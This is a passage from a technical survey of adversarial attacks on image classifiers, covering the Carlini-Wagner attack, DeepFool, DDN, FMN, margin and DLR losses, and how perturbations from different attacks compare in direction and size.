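The difference inside f is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f is positive until the two logits are equal. After that f is zero and only the norm term has a gradient, so the search moves back towards the original image. With a positive κ, f keeps falling until the target leads by κ. This gives a more confident error but a larger perturbation, and is useful mainly for transferring the attack to other models. An untargeted version replaces the difference with z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, the correct class's lead over the highest other logit.

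Carlini and Wagner chose this f after testing seven candidates on MNIST. With random target classes, cross-entropy led to perturbations about 25% larger than the logit margin did. The attack succeeded on only 44% of images when the margin was between probabilities instead of logits.

Their explanation is that c stays fixed during a run, so the two terms have to stay roughly in proportion. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability barely changes at first and then rises sharply. For one loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start such a search is far too large later.

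This fits losses built on the target's probability better than it fits cross-entropy. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, show that while the model is confident in some other class r, the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy is approximately ∇z_r − ∇z_t. That is the gradient of the logit margin, at full strength. It fades only once the model is confident in the target. The drawback of cross-entropy for a minimum-norm attack probably lies there, at the end of the search, because it goes on rewarding extra confidence after the target has won, while f with κ = 0 is flat. (PGD's untargeted cross-entropy has the opposite problem, a weak gradient at the start.)

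### Keeping pixel values valid

PGD clips the image after each step. Carlini and Wagner worried that clipping would upset optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective has a different problem, since a value pushed far past the limit has zero gradient and can get stuck there. They instead let the optimiser adjust a new variable w, which can be any real number, and set

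x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The image is valid for any w because tanh lies between −1 and 1. The drawback is that a pixel value v changes at a rate of 2v(1 − v) per unit of w, which is 0.5 at mid-grey but only 0.02 at v = 0.99. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, where w would be infinite, so the code stretches the range slightly.

The tanh change of variables is the most recognisable part of the attack, but replacing it with clipping after every step makes little difference. In Carlini and Wagner's own test with the logit margin and random targets, clipping after every step gave perturbations about 2% smaller than tanh did. Clipping inside the objective gave perturbations 18% larger than tanh did.

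The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found solutions of the same quality but took longer. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 Adam steps for each value of c, although 1,000 were enough to get within 5% of the optimum in 92% of cases. They also restarted from random points around the original image, no farther from it than the best adversarial example found so far.

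The last step rounds the image to 256 brightness levels. Rounding rarely undoes an FGSM perturbation of 0.1, but a minimum-norm result lies right at the decision boundary, and rounding can push it back to the correct side. When that happens, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the image is misclassified again.

### How c trades size against error

Take an image with two pixels, both at 0.5. The correct class leads the only other class by 1 logit, and changing the pixels by a and b reduces this lead by 4a + 3b. The untargeted objective is

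a² + b² + c · max(1 − 4a − 3b, 0)

The shortest perturbation that removes the lead is (0.16, 0.12), with length 0.2. The table shows plain gradient descent starting from the original image, with a step size of 0.01 and no tanh.

| c | Outcome | Length of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | settles with the correct class 0.875 ahead | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | settles with the correct class 0.5 ahead | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | first error after 80 steps | 0.2003 |
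| 1 | first error after 5 steps | 0.240 |
| 10 | first error after 1 step | 0.500 |

Below c = 0.08 the attack fails however long it runs, because the norm term outweighs the gain from an error. At c = 10 it succeeds at once, but with a perturbation two and a half times as long as necessary. The perturbation then shrinks by 2% a step, taking another 45 steps to reach about 0.201. In this linear example, a large c only slows the attack. On a real network, the first step may take the search to a part of the boundary that is farther from the image, and it may never reach the nearest part. Carlini and Wagner describe the early steps under a large c as overly greedy.

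Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that produces an error, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In 70% of cases, the solution at that c was within 5% of the best solution for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

No single value of c works for all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, a 65,000-fold range, with higher values often necessary for adversarially trained models. The best c also depends on the scale of the logits, since multiplying them all by 100 has the same effect on the objective as multiplying c by 100. Defensive distillation increases logits by about that factor, and the search over c compensates.

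The search over c is also why the attack needs so much computation. With nine values of c, Rony and colleagues counted about 36,000 gradient computations on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 for a typical PGD run.

### Why the L-infinity version has a moving threshold

Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they tried to build an L-infinity version by simply replacing ‖δ‖₂² with ‖δ‖_∞, because the L-infinity norm depends only on the entry with the largest magnitude. Suppose two entries of δ are 0.50 and 0.49. The norm term reduces the first but not the second, so the next step may produce 0.49 and 0.50, and the search can keep swapping the two forever.

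Their solution penalises every entry above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, the attack penalizes both entries in the example and reduces both. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the solution has every entry below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and solves again, starting from that solution. It ends when a solution has an entry that is not below τ. Getting τ from 1 to just under 8/255 takes 33 reductions. The attack starts c at a very low value and doubles it after each failure.

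The L-infinity version penalizes only the entries of the perturbation that exceed τ, so each round in effect searches for a misclassified input inside an L-infinity ball of radius τ, using a penalty rather than a projection to discourage larger changes. This makes it closer to a fixed-bound attack, repeated with ever smaller bounds, than the L2 version is, because the L2 objective always penalizes every changed value.

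### Cheaper ways to find a small perturbation

DeepFool predates Carlini-Wagner and needs no c. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from a linear classifier, for which the smallest perturbation that causes an error has an exact formula. If the correct class leads another class by m, and g is the gradient of that lead, the shortest L2 perturbation is −m·g/‖g‖₂², with length m/‖g‖₂. The attack computes this distance for every other class and steps towards the nearest. A network is not linear, so the attack recomputes the gradients after each step and repeats until the label changes, then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it has crossed the boundary. For L-infinity, each step changes every pixel value by the same amount and uses only the gradient's signs, like an FGSM step whose ε is calculated from the lead. In the two-pixel example, DeepFool would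 find (0.16, 0.12) under L2 and (0.143, 0.143) under L-infinity in one step, before the extra 2%. It does not then search for a smaller perturbation, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it may miss the minimum. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, Rony and colleagues measured a mean L2 norm of 0.180 for DeepFool after about 25 gradient computations, against 0.154 for Carlini-Wagner after 36,000.

Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), removes c by handling the direction and length of δ separately. Each iteration takes a step along the cross-entropy gradient, then rescales δ to length ε, which changes between iterations instead of serving as a fixed budget. If the current image already fools the model, ε shrinks by 5%; if not, it grows by 5%. The perturbation therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary, and the attack returns the shortest one that worked.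 On 1,000 ImageNet images, 100 iterations of DDN took under ten minutes and gave a mean norm of 0.38, with a success rate of 99.6%. Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours and gave a mean norm of 0.47, succeeding on every image. A minimum-norm attack can therefore return perturbations well above the minimum, even after a very long run.

DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity with an attack called FMN. FMN uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy. It also projects δ into the ball of radius ε, because always stretching δ to the surface, as DDN does, would hamper the search in other norms. Until it finds a first error, FMN sets ε with the same distance estimate as DeepFool. After that, it adjusts ε up and down by a percentage that shrinks over the run,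 so its steps across the boundary get smaller. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN rarely needs more than 100 steps.

### Four procedures called "CW"

The most faithful way to test Carlini-Wagner under a fixed budget ε is to run the attack unchanged and count only the results within ε, as Rony and colleagues do for their L2 comparisons. The attack doesn't use ε in its search, but this need not be a handicap. Pintor and colleagues compared PGD with FMN, which is also a minimum-norm attack. With 1,000 queries each on an ImageNet ResNet-18 and an L2 budget of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%.

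Counting the attack's successes within a fixed bound is fair only if the bound uses the norm that the attack minimises. An L2 attack can change a few pixels by a large amount, so its result may exceed an L-infinity bound and count as a failure even if an equally effective perturbation exists within that bound.

Some researchers instead keep the perturbation within the bound by clipping or projecting it, either once at the end or after every step. Others run PGD with the logit margin as its loss, which leaves out the norm term, the constant c, the tanh change of variables and the Adam optimizer. This version keeps optimizing the margin after the input is first misclassified, so nothing in it makes the perturbation smaller than the bound requires.

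The two-pixel example is enough to separate them. Suppose the budget is 0.15 in L-infinity, and the L2 attack uses a well-chosen c.

| Procedure | Perturbation | Remaining lead of the correct class | Result at ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attack, count if within ε | (0.16, 0.12) | 0 | failure, too large |
| L2 attack, clipped once at the end | (0.15, 0.12) | 0.04 | failure, no error |
| L2 attack, clipped after every step | (0.15, 0.133) | 0 | success, just |
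| PGD on the margin loss | (0.15, 0.15) | −0.05 | success |

Every row uses the same model, image and budget. Clipping at each step works where clipping at the end fails because the attack can use the second pixel to make up for the change that clipping removes from the first.

Papers don't always give enough detail to tell which procedure was used. Liu and colleagues, who compare SDM with "C&W" under L-infinity and L2 budgets, write that they "adopt the same strategy as PGD to constrain the perturbation budget of C&W", which suggests projection. They also give C&W a step size of 2/255, which would suit margin-loss PGD, but later contrast the two attacks as "iterative gradient ascent versus direct perturbation minimization". Their C&W may still have penalized perturbation size, because raising the L2 budget from 2.5 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10 left its success rate at about 94.7%, while PGD's rose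 from 99.87% to 99.99%. If the budget had been the only limit on the perturbation, C&W's success rate should have risen too.

A fourth procedure fixes c and sets no ε. The library adversarial-attacks-pytorch offers a "CW" attack that defaults to c = 1 and 50 steps, and its documentation warns that this c may not easily produce adversarial images. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines ten attacks, including L-infinity attacks at 7/255 and a "CW" attack with c = 10 and 100 steps, for which it lists no ε. This suits DASH, which controls visual similarity rather than a norm. But running the attack with a fixed c doesn't keep the perturbation within a budget or involve a serious search for the smallest one, so its success rate should not be included in a comparison of attacks under the same norm constraint.

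### The margin loss and the DLR loss

Margin-loss PGD deserves a comparison of its own, because it isolates one ingredient of Carlini-Wagner. Croce and Hein call that ingredient the "CW loss" and write it for untargeted attacks as

CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The Carlini-Wagner loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. On the 43 models that Croce and Hein used to compare PGD with APGD, replacing cross-entropy with this loss lowered mean robust accuracy by more than four points under either attack, to 50.42% for PGD and 49.46% for APGD. Replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by less than one point with either loss. So when "CW" beats "PGD" in a table of L-infinity results, the loss alone may account for the gap.

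The margin still grows or shrinks when a model rescales its logits. Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If the model multiplies its logits by 100, the CW loss becomes −200 and the DLR loss stays at −0.5.

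The DLR loss divides one difference of logits by another, so it doesn't change when every logit is scaled by the factor of 100 or has 10 added to it. Neither change affects the classifier's prediction. Dividing by a single logit, such as z_y, would also cancel the factor of 100, but adding 10 to every logit would change the ratio.

The denominator also steers the attack, which maximizes the loss, toward points where one wrong class has a much higher logit than the other wrong classes. Logits of 5, 4 and 3.9 give a DLR loss of −0.91, while 5, 4 and 1 give −0.25, although the correct class leads by 1 in both cases.

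The protection against rescaling matters little for PGD, because an L-infinity step uses only the gradient's signs and an L2 step only its direction. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant changes neither, unless the numbers become so extreme that the computer rounds them to zero. On average, the two losses were nearly equal under PGD, at 50.42% for CW and 50.47% for DLR, and the DLR loss was ahead by about one point under APGD. DLR's advantage was in the worst cases, since on individual models the CW loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

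AutoAttack uses a targeted form with z_y − z_t in the numerator and runs APGD against nine target classes in turn. Croce and Hein also replace z_π3 in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without this change, the fraction would equal −1 everywhere nearby and have zero gradient if the target were the third-ranked class.

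## Do attacks with the same bound find the same perturbation?

On a linear model with two classes, attacks with the same bound almost always find the same perturbation. Deep networks differ from that model in several ways, each of which can lead the attacks to different perturbations.

### Three pixel values and a straight boundary

Suppose an image has only three values, all far enough from black and full brightness to move freely, and a classifier computes the score

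s(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + b

where b is a constant. It predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The image belongs to class A and has a score of 0.4, so an attack has to lower the score by more than 0.4.

The weights are w = (3, −1, 0.5). Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the strongest attack lowers the first and third input values by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The score then falls by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.45, to −0.05, and the model predicts class B. FGSM finds this perturbation in one step. PGD finds it from any starting point if it takes enough steps, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. Cross-entropy and the margin loss both lead to the same perturbation, because their gradients are multiples of w.

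A minimum-norm attack can stop sooner, once each value has changed by 0.4/4.5, or about 0.089. Its perturbation has the same direction as FGSM's but is 11% shorter.

Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × √(3² + 1² + 0.5²) = 0.32, which leaves it at 0.08. Every attack fails because the nearest misclassified input is 0.125 away, outside the budget.

| Attack | Budget | Perturbation | Final score |
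|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity 0.1 | (−0.100, 0.100, −0.100) | −0.05 |
| PGD, all steps | L-infinity 0.1 | (−0.100, 0.100, −0.100) | −0.05 |
| PGD, stopped at the first error | L-infinity 0.1 | (−0.100, 0.090, −0.070) | −0.025 |
| Minimum-norm, L-infinity | none | (−0.089, 0.089, −0.089) | 0 |
| Best possible L2 attack | L2 0.1 | (−0.094, 0.031, −0.016) | 0.08 |
| Minimum-norm, L2 | none | (−0.117, 0.039, −0.020) | 0 |

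The PGD run that stops early starts at (0.02, −0.06, 0.08) and takes three steps of 0.05. One more step would bring it to FGSM's corner.

Researchers usually compare the directions of two perturbations by their cosine similarity:

cos(δ, δ′) = Σᵢ δᵢδ′ᵢ / (‖δ‖₂ ‖δ′‖₂)

The cosine between two perturbations is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. FGSM and the L-infinity minimum-norm attack have a cosine of 1 here, and the PGD run that stops early has a cosine of 0.99 with both. The L2 perturbations have a cosine of 0.81 with FGSM's, because they keep the proportions of the weights while FGSM keeps only the signs. So some of the difference between an L2 attack and an L-infinity attack comes from the norm alone.

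Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, their cosine is nearly always within 0.04 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 between two perturbations is far from chance. If both perturbations change every value by exactly ε, the cosine also determines how many values they change in the same direction, which is 75% at a cosine of 0.5 and half at a cosine of 0.

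### When the gradient turns

FGSM relies on the gradient staying nearly constant throughout the ball. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked gradient alignment while training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255. Within a single pass through the training data, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, and the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped with it. Because the attacks and the budget were fixed, these drops came from changes in the network. In a smaller network with one layer of four filters, they traced the same collapse to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient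 alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

*Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2020) gives the same explanation in terms of curvature, measured as the change in the gradient between an image and its FGSM-perturbed version. As this change approaches zero, the FGSM and PGD directions become identical.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran FGSM and ten-step PGD on the same CIFAR-10 images and models with the same L-infinity budget. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations.

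| Model | Cosine at 8/255 | Cosine at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 20 passes through the data | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 100 passes | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28, 100 passes | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Trained on PGD examples at 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Trained on PGD examples at 16/255 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

On the fully trained ordinary networks, FGSM and PGD find almost unrelated perturbations. If both perturbations used the whole budget on every value, a cosine of 0.06 would mean that their signs matched on 53% of the values, compared with 50% by chance. Under the same assumption, a cosine of 0.72 on the model trained on PGD examples at 8/255 would mean a match on 86%.

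Nine published defences that Gomes tested had FGSM-PGD cosines between 0.65 and 0.77 at 8/255. Two others, which Gomes had already suspected of gradient masking, had cosines of 0.45 and 0.48. In gradient masking, a model's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Gomes proposes the cosine as a test for gradient masking that takes little compute, but cautions that its normal level depends on the network's architecture.

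Adversarial training probably leads the attacks to more similar perturbations by making the loss more linear. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the gap between the true loss at a perturbed image and a linear approximation of it, and reports that training with more PGD steps makes the loss surface more linear. A smaller ε also makes the perturbations more similar, since the gradient has less distance over which to change direction. Mądry and colleagues found that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM's result to be close to PGD's.

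### Several wrong classes

Attacks can also disagree on a model with no curvature if it has more than two classes. For example, suppose an image has two values, which an attack changes by a and b. The correct class leads class B by 0.4 + 4a and class C by 0.2 + b, and the L2 budget is 0.15.

C has the higher score of the two wrong classes, but B's boundary is closer. Reaching B takes a change of 0.4/4 = 0.1, while reaching C takes 0.2, which is over the budget. Three attacks that start from the original image treat this choice differently:

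- DeepFool compares the distances and goes to (−0.1, 0), on the boundary with B.
- PGD on the margin loss follows the wrong class with the highest logit, which is C. It goes to (0, −0.15), where the correct class still leads by 0.05. Every further step points out of the ball, and the projection brings it back.
- Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, here 0.27 for B and 0.33 for C. One full-length step along its gradient leads to (−0.143, −0.044), where B is ahead by 0.17.

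DeepFool and margin-loss PGD therefore return perpendicular perturbations, and only DeepFool's reaches a boundary. Margin-loss PGD can succeed with a random start. If it starts where a < −0.05 (roughly), B scores higher than the other wrong class, so the attack moves toward B instead.

An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes, which leaves far more room for such disagreements. Even DeepFool may choose a different wrong class when the norm changes. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) gives a general form of DeepFool that divides the lead over each class by the L2 norm of that lead's gradient for an L2 attack, and by the L1 norm for an L-infinity attack.

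### Starts, steps and stopping

The same researchers break attacks down into six interchangeable parts: the loss, the norm, the optimiser, an optional random start, an optional change of variables such as Carlini and Wagner's tanh, and a "saliency map", a rule for combining the gradients of the class scores into one direction. Combining their options for each part gives 576 attacks, only eight of which were already known. PGD differs from BIM in only one of these parts, but from Carlini-Wagner in most of them. If PGD and Carlini-Wagner return different perturbations, we can't tell from the comparison alone which part is responsible.

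A random start can change where an attack ends with little effect on how often it succeeds. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports that a model kept 43.20% robust accuracy against seven-step PGD started from a random point and 43.27% when the attack started from the original image. Minimum-norm attacks can use random starts too. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which always takes the same path from the original image. Its optional restarts begin at random points half as far from the image as the best adversarial example found so far.

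The step rule also affects the path. *Rethinking PGD Attack* tests a PGD variant that steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs. With signed steps, the average change to the perturbation shrank from 0.0167 on the first step to 0.0032 on the seventh. With raw gradients it shrank only from 0.0116 to 0.0048, so the perturbation had settled less by the end of the attack, and the model's accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with signed steps.

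PGD-type steps tend to keep moving toward the same local maximum, while some other step rules are designed to vary the search more. *WITCHcraft* (2019) gives every pixel value its own random step size, which keeps the attack from bouncing between two points. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) builds each step partly from earlier ones. That attack did about as well with one run of 500 steps as with five random restarts of 100 steps each, so its steps seem to provide the variety that PGD gets from restarts.

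WITCHcraft also stops as soon as the classifier makes an error. In the three-value example, stopping early barely changed the perturbation's direction. It can have a larger effect on a curved loss surface, where the skipped steps might have turned the perturbation in a different direction.

### One attack, a hundred thousand times

Attributing a difference between attacks to the algorithm requires knowing how much two runs of the same algorithm differ. In the best-known measurement, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with 100,000 restarts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

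For each of the five example images plotted from each dataset, the final losses from different runs are close together, both on an ordinary network and on one trained on PGD examples. The losses are much lower on the PGD-trained network. A defender who only wants to know how high the loss can go learns nearly as much from one run as from thousands.

The perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that distance is about 1.42 in L2, while opposite corners of the ball are 3.48 apart.

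These figures suggest that the random starts affected the final perturbations. Two perturbations at right angles that both changed every value by the full ε would be 2.46 apart. If the true distances are nearer 1.42, many values must have changed by less than ε, and some of the starting noise may have remained after the search. Mądry and colleagues describe the distances and angles only in words, so it is hard to say how much of the noise remained.

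Along a straight line between two of the maxima, the loss dips in the middle but stays considerably higher than at a random point in the ball, so they are not isolated peaks.

On ordinary networks, FGSM and PGD perturbations seem to differ no more than the perturbations from two PGD runs. The cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD is 0.06 or 0.07 in Gomes's measurements, compared with near zero between two PGD runs.

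The angle between perturbations from different PGD runs is probably smaller in networks trained to resist attack. If two PGD runs each have a cosine of 0.72 with the FGSM perturbation and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other should be about 0.72², or 0.52, which is an angle of 59°. This is well below 90°, so angles near 90° may occur mainly in ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues do not report the angles separately for the two kinds of network.

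Randomness inside the model can have the same effect as a random start. Some defences clean each image with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, before classifying it. The noise differs from run to run. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares attacks run with fresh noise to PGD run with the noise fixed at the values used in the test. None of the fresh-noise attacks produced perturbations with a cosine similarity above about 0.2 to those from the fixed-noise version.

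### What averaging brings out

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that perturbations from different attacks, even if they are this scattered, share a picture of the object, hidden by noise.

Their main experiment used 200 ImageNet images, ten from each of 20 classes, and three untargeted gradient attacks: BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. They attacked each image on 270 networks with varied architectures. For each network they made ten copies of the image with slightly different random noise, which gave 2,700 perturbations per image and attack. They averaged these into one perturbation to cancel noise peculiar to one network or copy and keep what the perturbations share.

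Single perturbations looked like noise, but the averaged ones resembled a negative of the object in the image, such as the outline of a shark. Adding such a perturbation to the image lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. People who were shown only the averaged BIM perturbations, with their signs flipped back and the contrast rescaled, named the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% by chance.

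The researchers kept only the part of each perturbation inside the object's hand-labelled outline, then computed the cosine between the perturbations that different attacks produced for the same image. The table gives the range of the averages over the 200 images.

| What each perturbation is | Perturbations averaged | Cosine between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on one network, ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
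| Average over 270 networks | 270 | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Average over 270 networks with 10 noisy copies each | 2,700 | 0.43 to 0.64 |

The attacks did not share a budget. BIM had an L-infinity budget (ε) of 0.02, or about 5/255, and took 50 steps. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool had no ε. Carlini-Wagner ran for 1,000 steps with c and κ both fixed at 5, and DeepFool considered only the ten highest-scoring classes, for speed.

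The difference in norm directly distorts these numbers, but the difference in size does not, because the cosine ignores length. BIM is an L-infinity attack, while Carlini-Wagner usually minimises L2. Even on a linear model with normally distributed weights, the best perturbations for those two norms have a cosine of only about 0.80, close to the 0.81 in the three-value example. Matching the norms might therefore have raised some of the figures.

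Restricting the comparison to outlines, by contrast, probably raises the cosines. Menn and colleagues chose that region because the recognisable features lie there, so cosines over whole images may well be lower. They avoided another source of false agreement by not clipping the attacked images to the valid pixel range. Clipping forces the perturbation to be zero or negative wherever the image is at full brightness, which makes any perturbation look a little like a negative of the image.

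The part of the perturbation inside the outlines also lowers accuracy more than the part outside. The researchers rescaled every value in each averaged perturbation to plus or minus 0.02, applied either the inside or the outside part to the images, and tested four networks. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0% with the inside part, and to between 60.6% and 69.0% with the outside part, even though the outside covers more of the image.

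The figures for a single network come closest to how these attacks are ordinarily used. They are low but clearly above chance, and higher than the cosine between two PGD runs that Mądry and colleagues describe. BIM and DeepFool both start from the original image, so a shared starting point may increase agreement more than a shared algorithm does. However, the two studies used different datasets, budgets and regions of the image, so the exact gap is not very informative.

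### How many directions lead to an error

An image can have many adversarial perturbations at right angles to one another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) calculated how many there can be under an L2 bound if the loss is linear.

Let g be the gradient, and suppose an attack needs to raise the loss by γ. Moving a distance ε along g raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. A perturbation of the same length in another direction only has to achieve a fraction α = γ/(ε‖g‖₂) of that. The largest number of such perturbations that can all be at right angles to one another is

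k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

The upper limit holds because the squares of g's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖₂². If each component is at least α‖g‖₂, there can be no more than 1/α² directions.

For a linear classifier, α is the distance to the boundary divided by the budget. In the three-value example, the boundary is 0.125 away, so an L2 budget of 0.125 allows one direction, 0.177 allows two and 0.217 allows three. The number of directions grows with the square of the budget.

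Tramèr and colleagues applied this construction to MNIST networks with an L2 budget of 5. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular adversarial perturbations per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. On a convolutional network, they found an average of 15.18. These directions span a connected region. When the researchers picked random perturbations of length 5 from the space between them, 99% fooled the fully connected network and 80% fooled the convolutional one.

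The number of directions found depends on the search method. A search restricted to the region where the network is exactly linear found an average of 2.58 directions on the fully connected network. The number depends even more on the budget, and a budget of 5 is large for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues say that perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.5 on these digits could confuse even a person. On a linear model, halving the budget would cut 44 directions to 11.

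In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let PGD change only a random subset of an image's values and measured its success on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Success fell substantially only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the values. It depended on ε multiplied by the share of values available under L-infinity, and by the square root of that share under L2. An attack confined to a tenth of the values would thus need an ε ten times as large under L-infinity, or 3.2 times as large under L2, to succeed as often as one that could change every value.

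Godfrey and colleagues derive both rules from a linear model like the three-value one. If two attacks could each change only a tenth of an image, and those tenths didn't overlap, their perturbations would have a cosine of zero. Both attacks could still succeed with a large enough budget.

### One shared signal or many solutions?

The averaged perturbations suggest that attacks find one common signal plus noise, while the restarts and the perpendicular directions suggest many separate solutions.

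The simplest version of the common-signal view predicts more agreement than Menn and colleagues found. In that version, every perturbation is the sum of a signal, identical for all attacks and networks, and noise that is independent each time. A cosine of 0.13 between single perturbations would then mean that the noise has 6.7 times the squared length of the signal. Averaging 270 perturbations would divide the noise's squared length by 270 and raise the cosine to about 0.98. The measured cosines reach only 0.40 to 0.58, and averaging ten times as many perturbations raises them by at most a few hundredths.

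Two attacks on the same network probably share features specific to that network, so the single-network figures would overstate the common signal. Each attack may also leave its own pattern that averaging cannot remove, such as the uniform step sizes of an L-infinity attack.

Many different perturbations can still share a common component. In the three-value model, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary under L2 has length 0.125. Two perturbations that point 45° to either side of it must each be 0.177 long to reach the boundary. They are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero, yet their average is exactly the shortest perturbation. Similarly, the largest set of perpendicular perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues construct has an average that points along the gradient. A cosine near zero between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that they exploit different weaknesses.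 Individual perturbations may also look quite different even if their average shows a clear picture, so the average is weak evidence that they look alike.

But a shared component along the gradient can't explain every PGD solution. Mądry and colleagues found some that point partly against the gradient at the original image, and the overall correlation between the solutions and that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. The construction by Tramèr and colleagues can't find solutions that point partly against the gradient, because it is limited to directions in which the gradient predicts a higher loss.

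## Do attacks with the same bound make changes of the same size?

The budget ε is the largest norm an attack's perturbation may have, and the realized norm is the norm it actually has. The two are almost always equal for FGSM under an L-infinity budget, but they can differ greatly for other attacks. Even perturbations with the same L-infinity norm can differ several-fold in L2 norm.

### Why FGSM and PGD use the whole budget

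FGSM and PGD maximise a loss that has no term for the size of the change, so the loss doesn't favour smaller changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, depicts PGD as usually moving along the boundary of the norm ball.

If an attack changes just one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by ε, the L-infinity norm of the whole change equals ε, no matter how little the other values change. Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative attacks with a limit of 32 brightness levels sometimes didn't change even one value by the full 32.

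The three perturbations in this table all have an L-infinity norm of 8/255.

| Change, in brightness levels | L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for all 3,072 values | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| 8 for 300 values, 1 for the rest | 0.58 | 20.3 |
| 8 for one value, 1 for the rest | 0.22 | 12.1 |

FGSM produces the first when no pixel value has to be clipped to the valid range, and its L2 norm is eight times that of the last. PGD's change usually has a smaller L2 norm than FGSM's, but a random start keeps it from being very small, because a random point in this ball has an L2 norm of about 1.00.

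Clipping to the valid pixel range can also shrink FGSM's perturbation. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, so clipping cancels any change that would darken them. If clipping cancelled the change to half the pixels at a budget of 0.3, the L2 norm would fall from 8.40 to about 5.9, while the L-infinity norm would stay at 0.3.

### Stopping at the first error

The size of the change can depend more on when an attack stops than on which attack it is. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran BIM in two ways on small networks. One version stopped as soon as the classifier made an error, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past the point where the first error usually occurs. The table gives the mean L2 norms, including those for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

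| Dataset | FGSM | BIM, stopped at the first error | BIM, run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.22 | 2.62 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.74 | 0.48 | 2.14 |
| SVHN | 7.08 | 0.83 | 6.56 |

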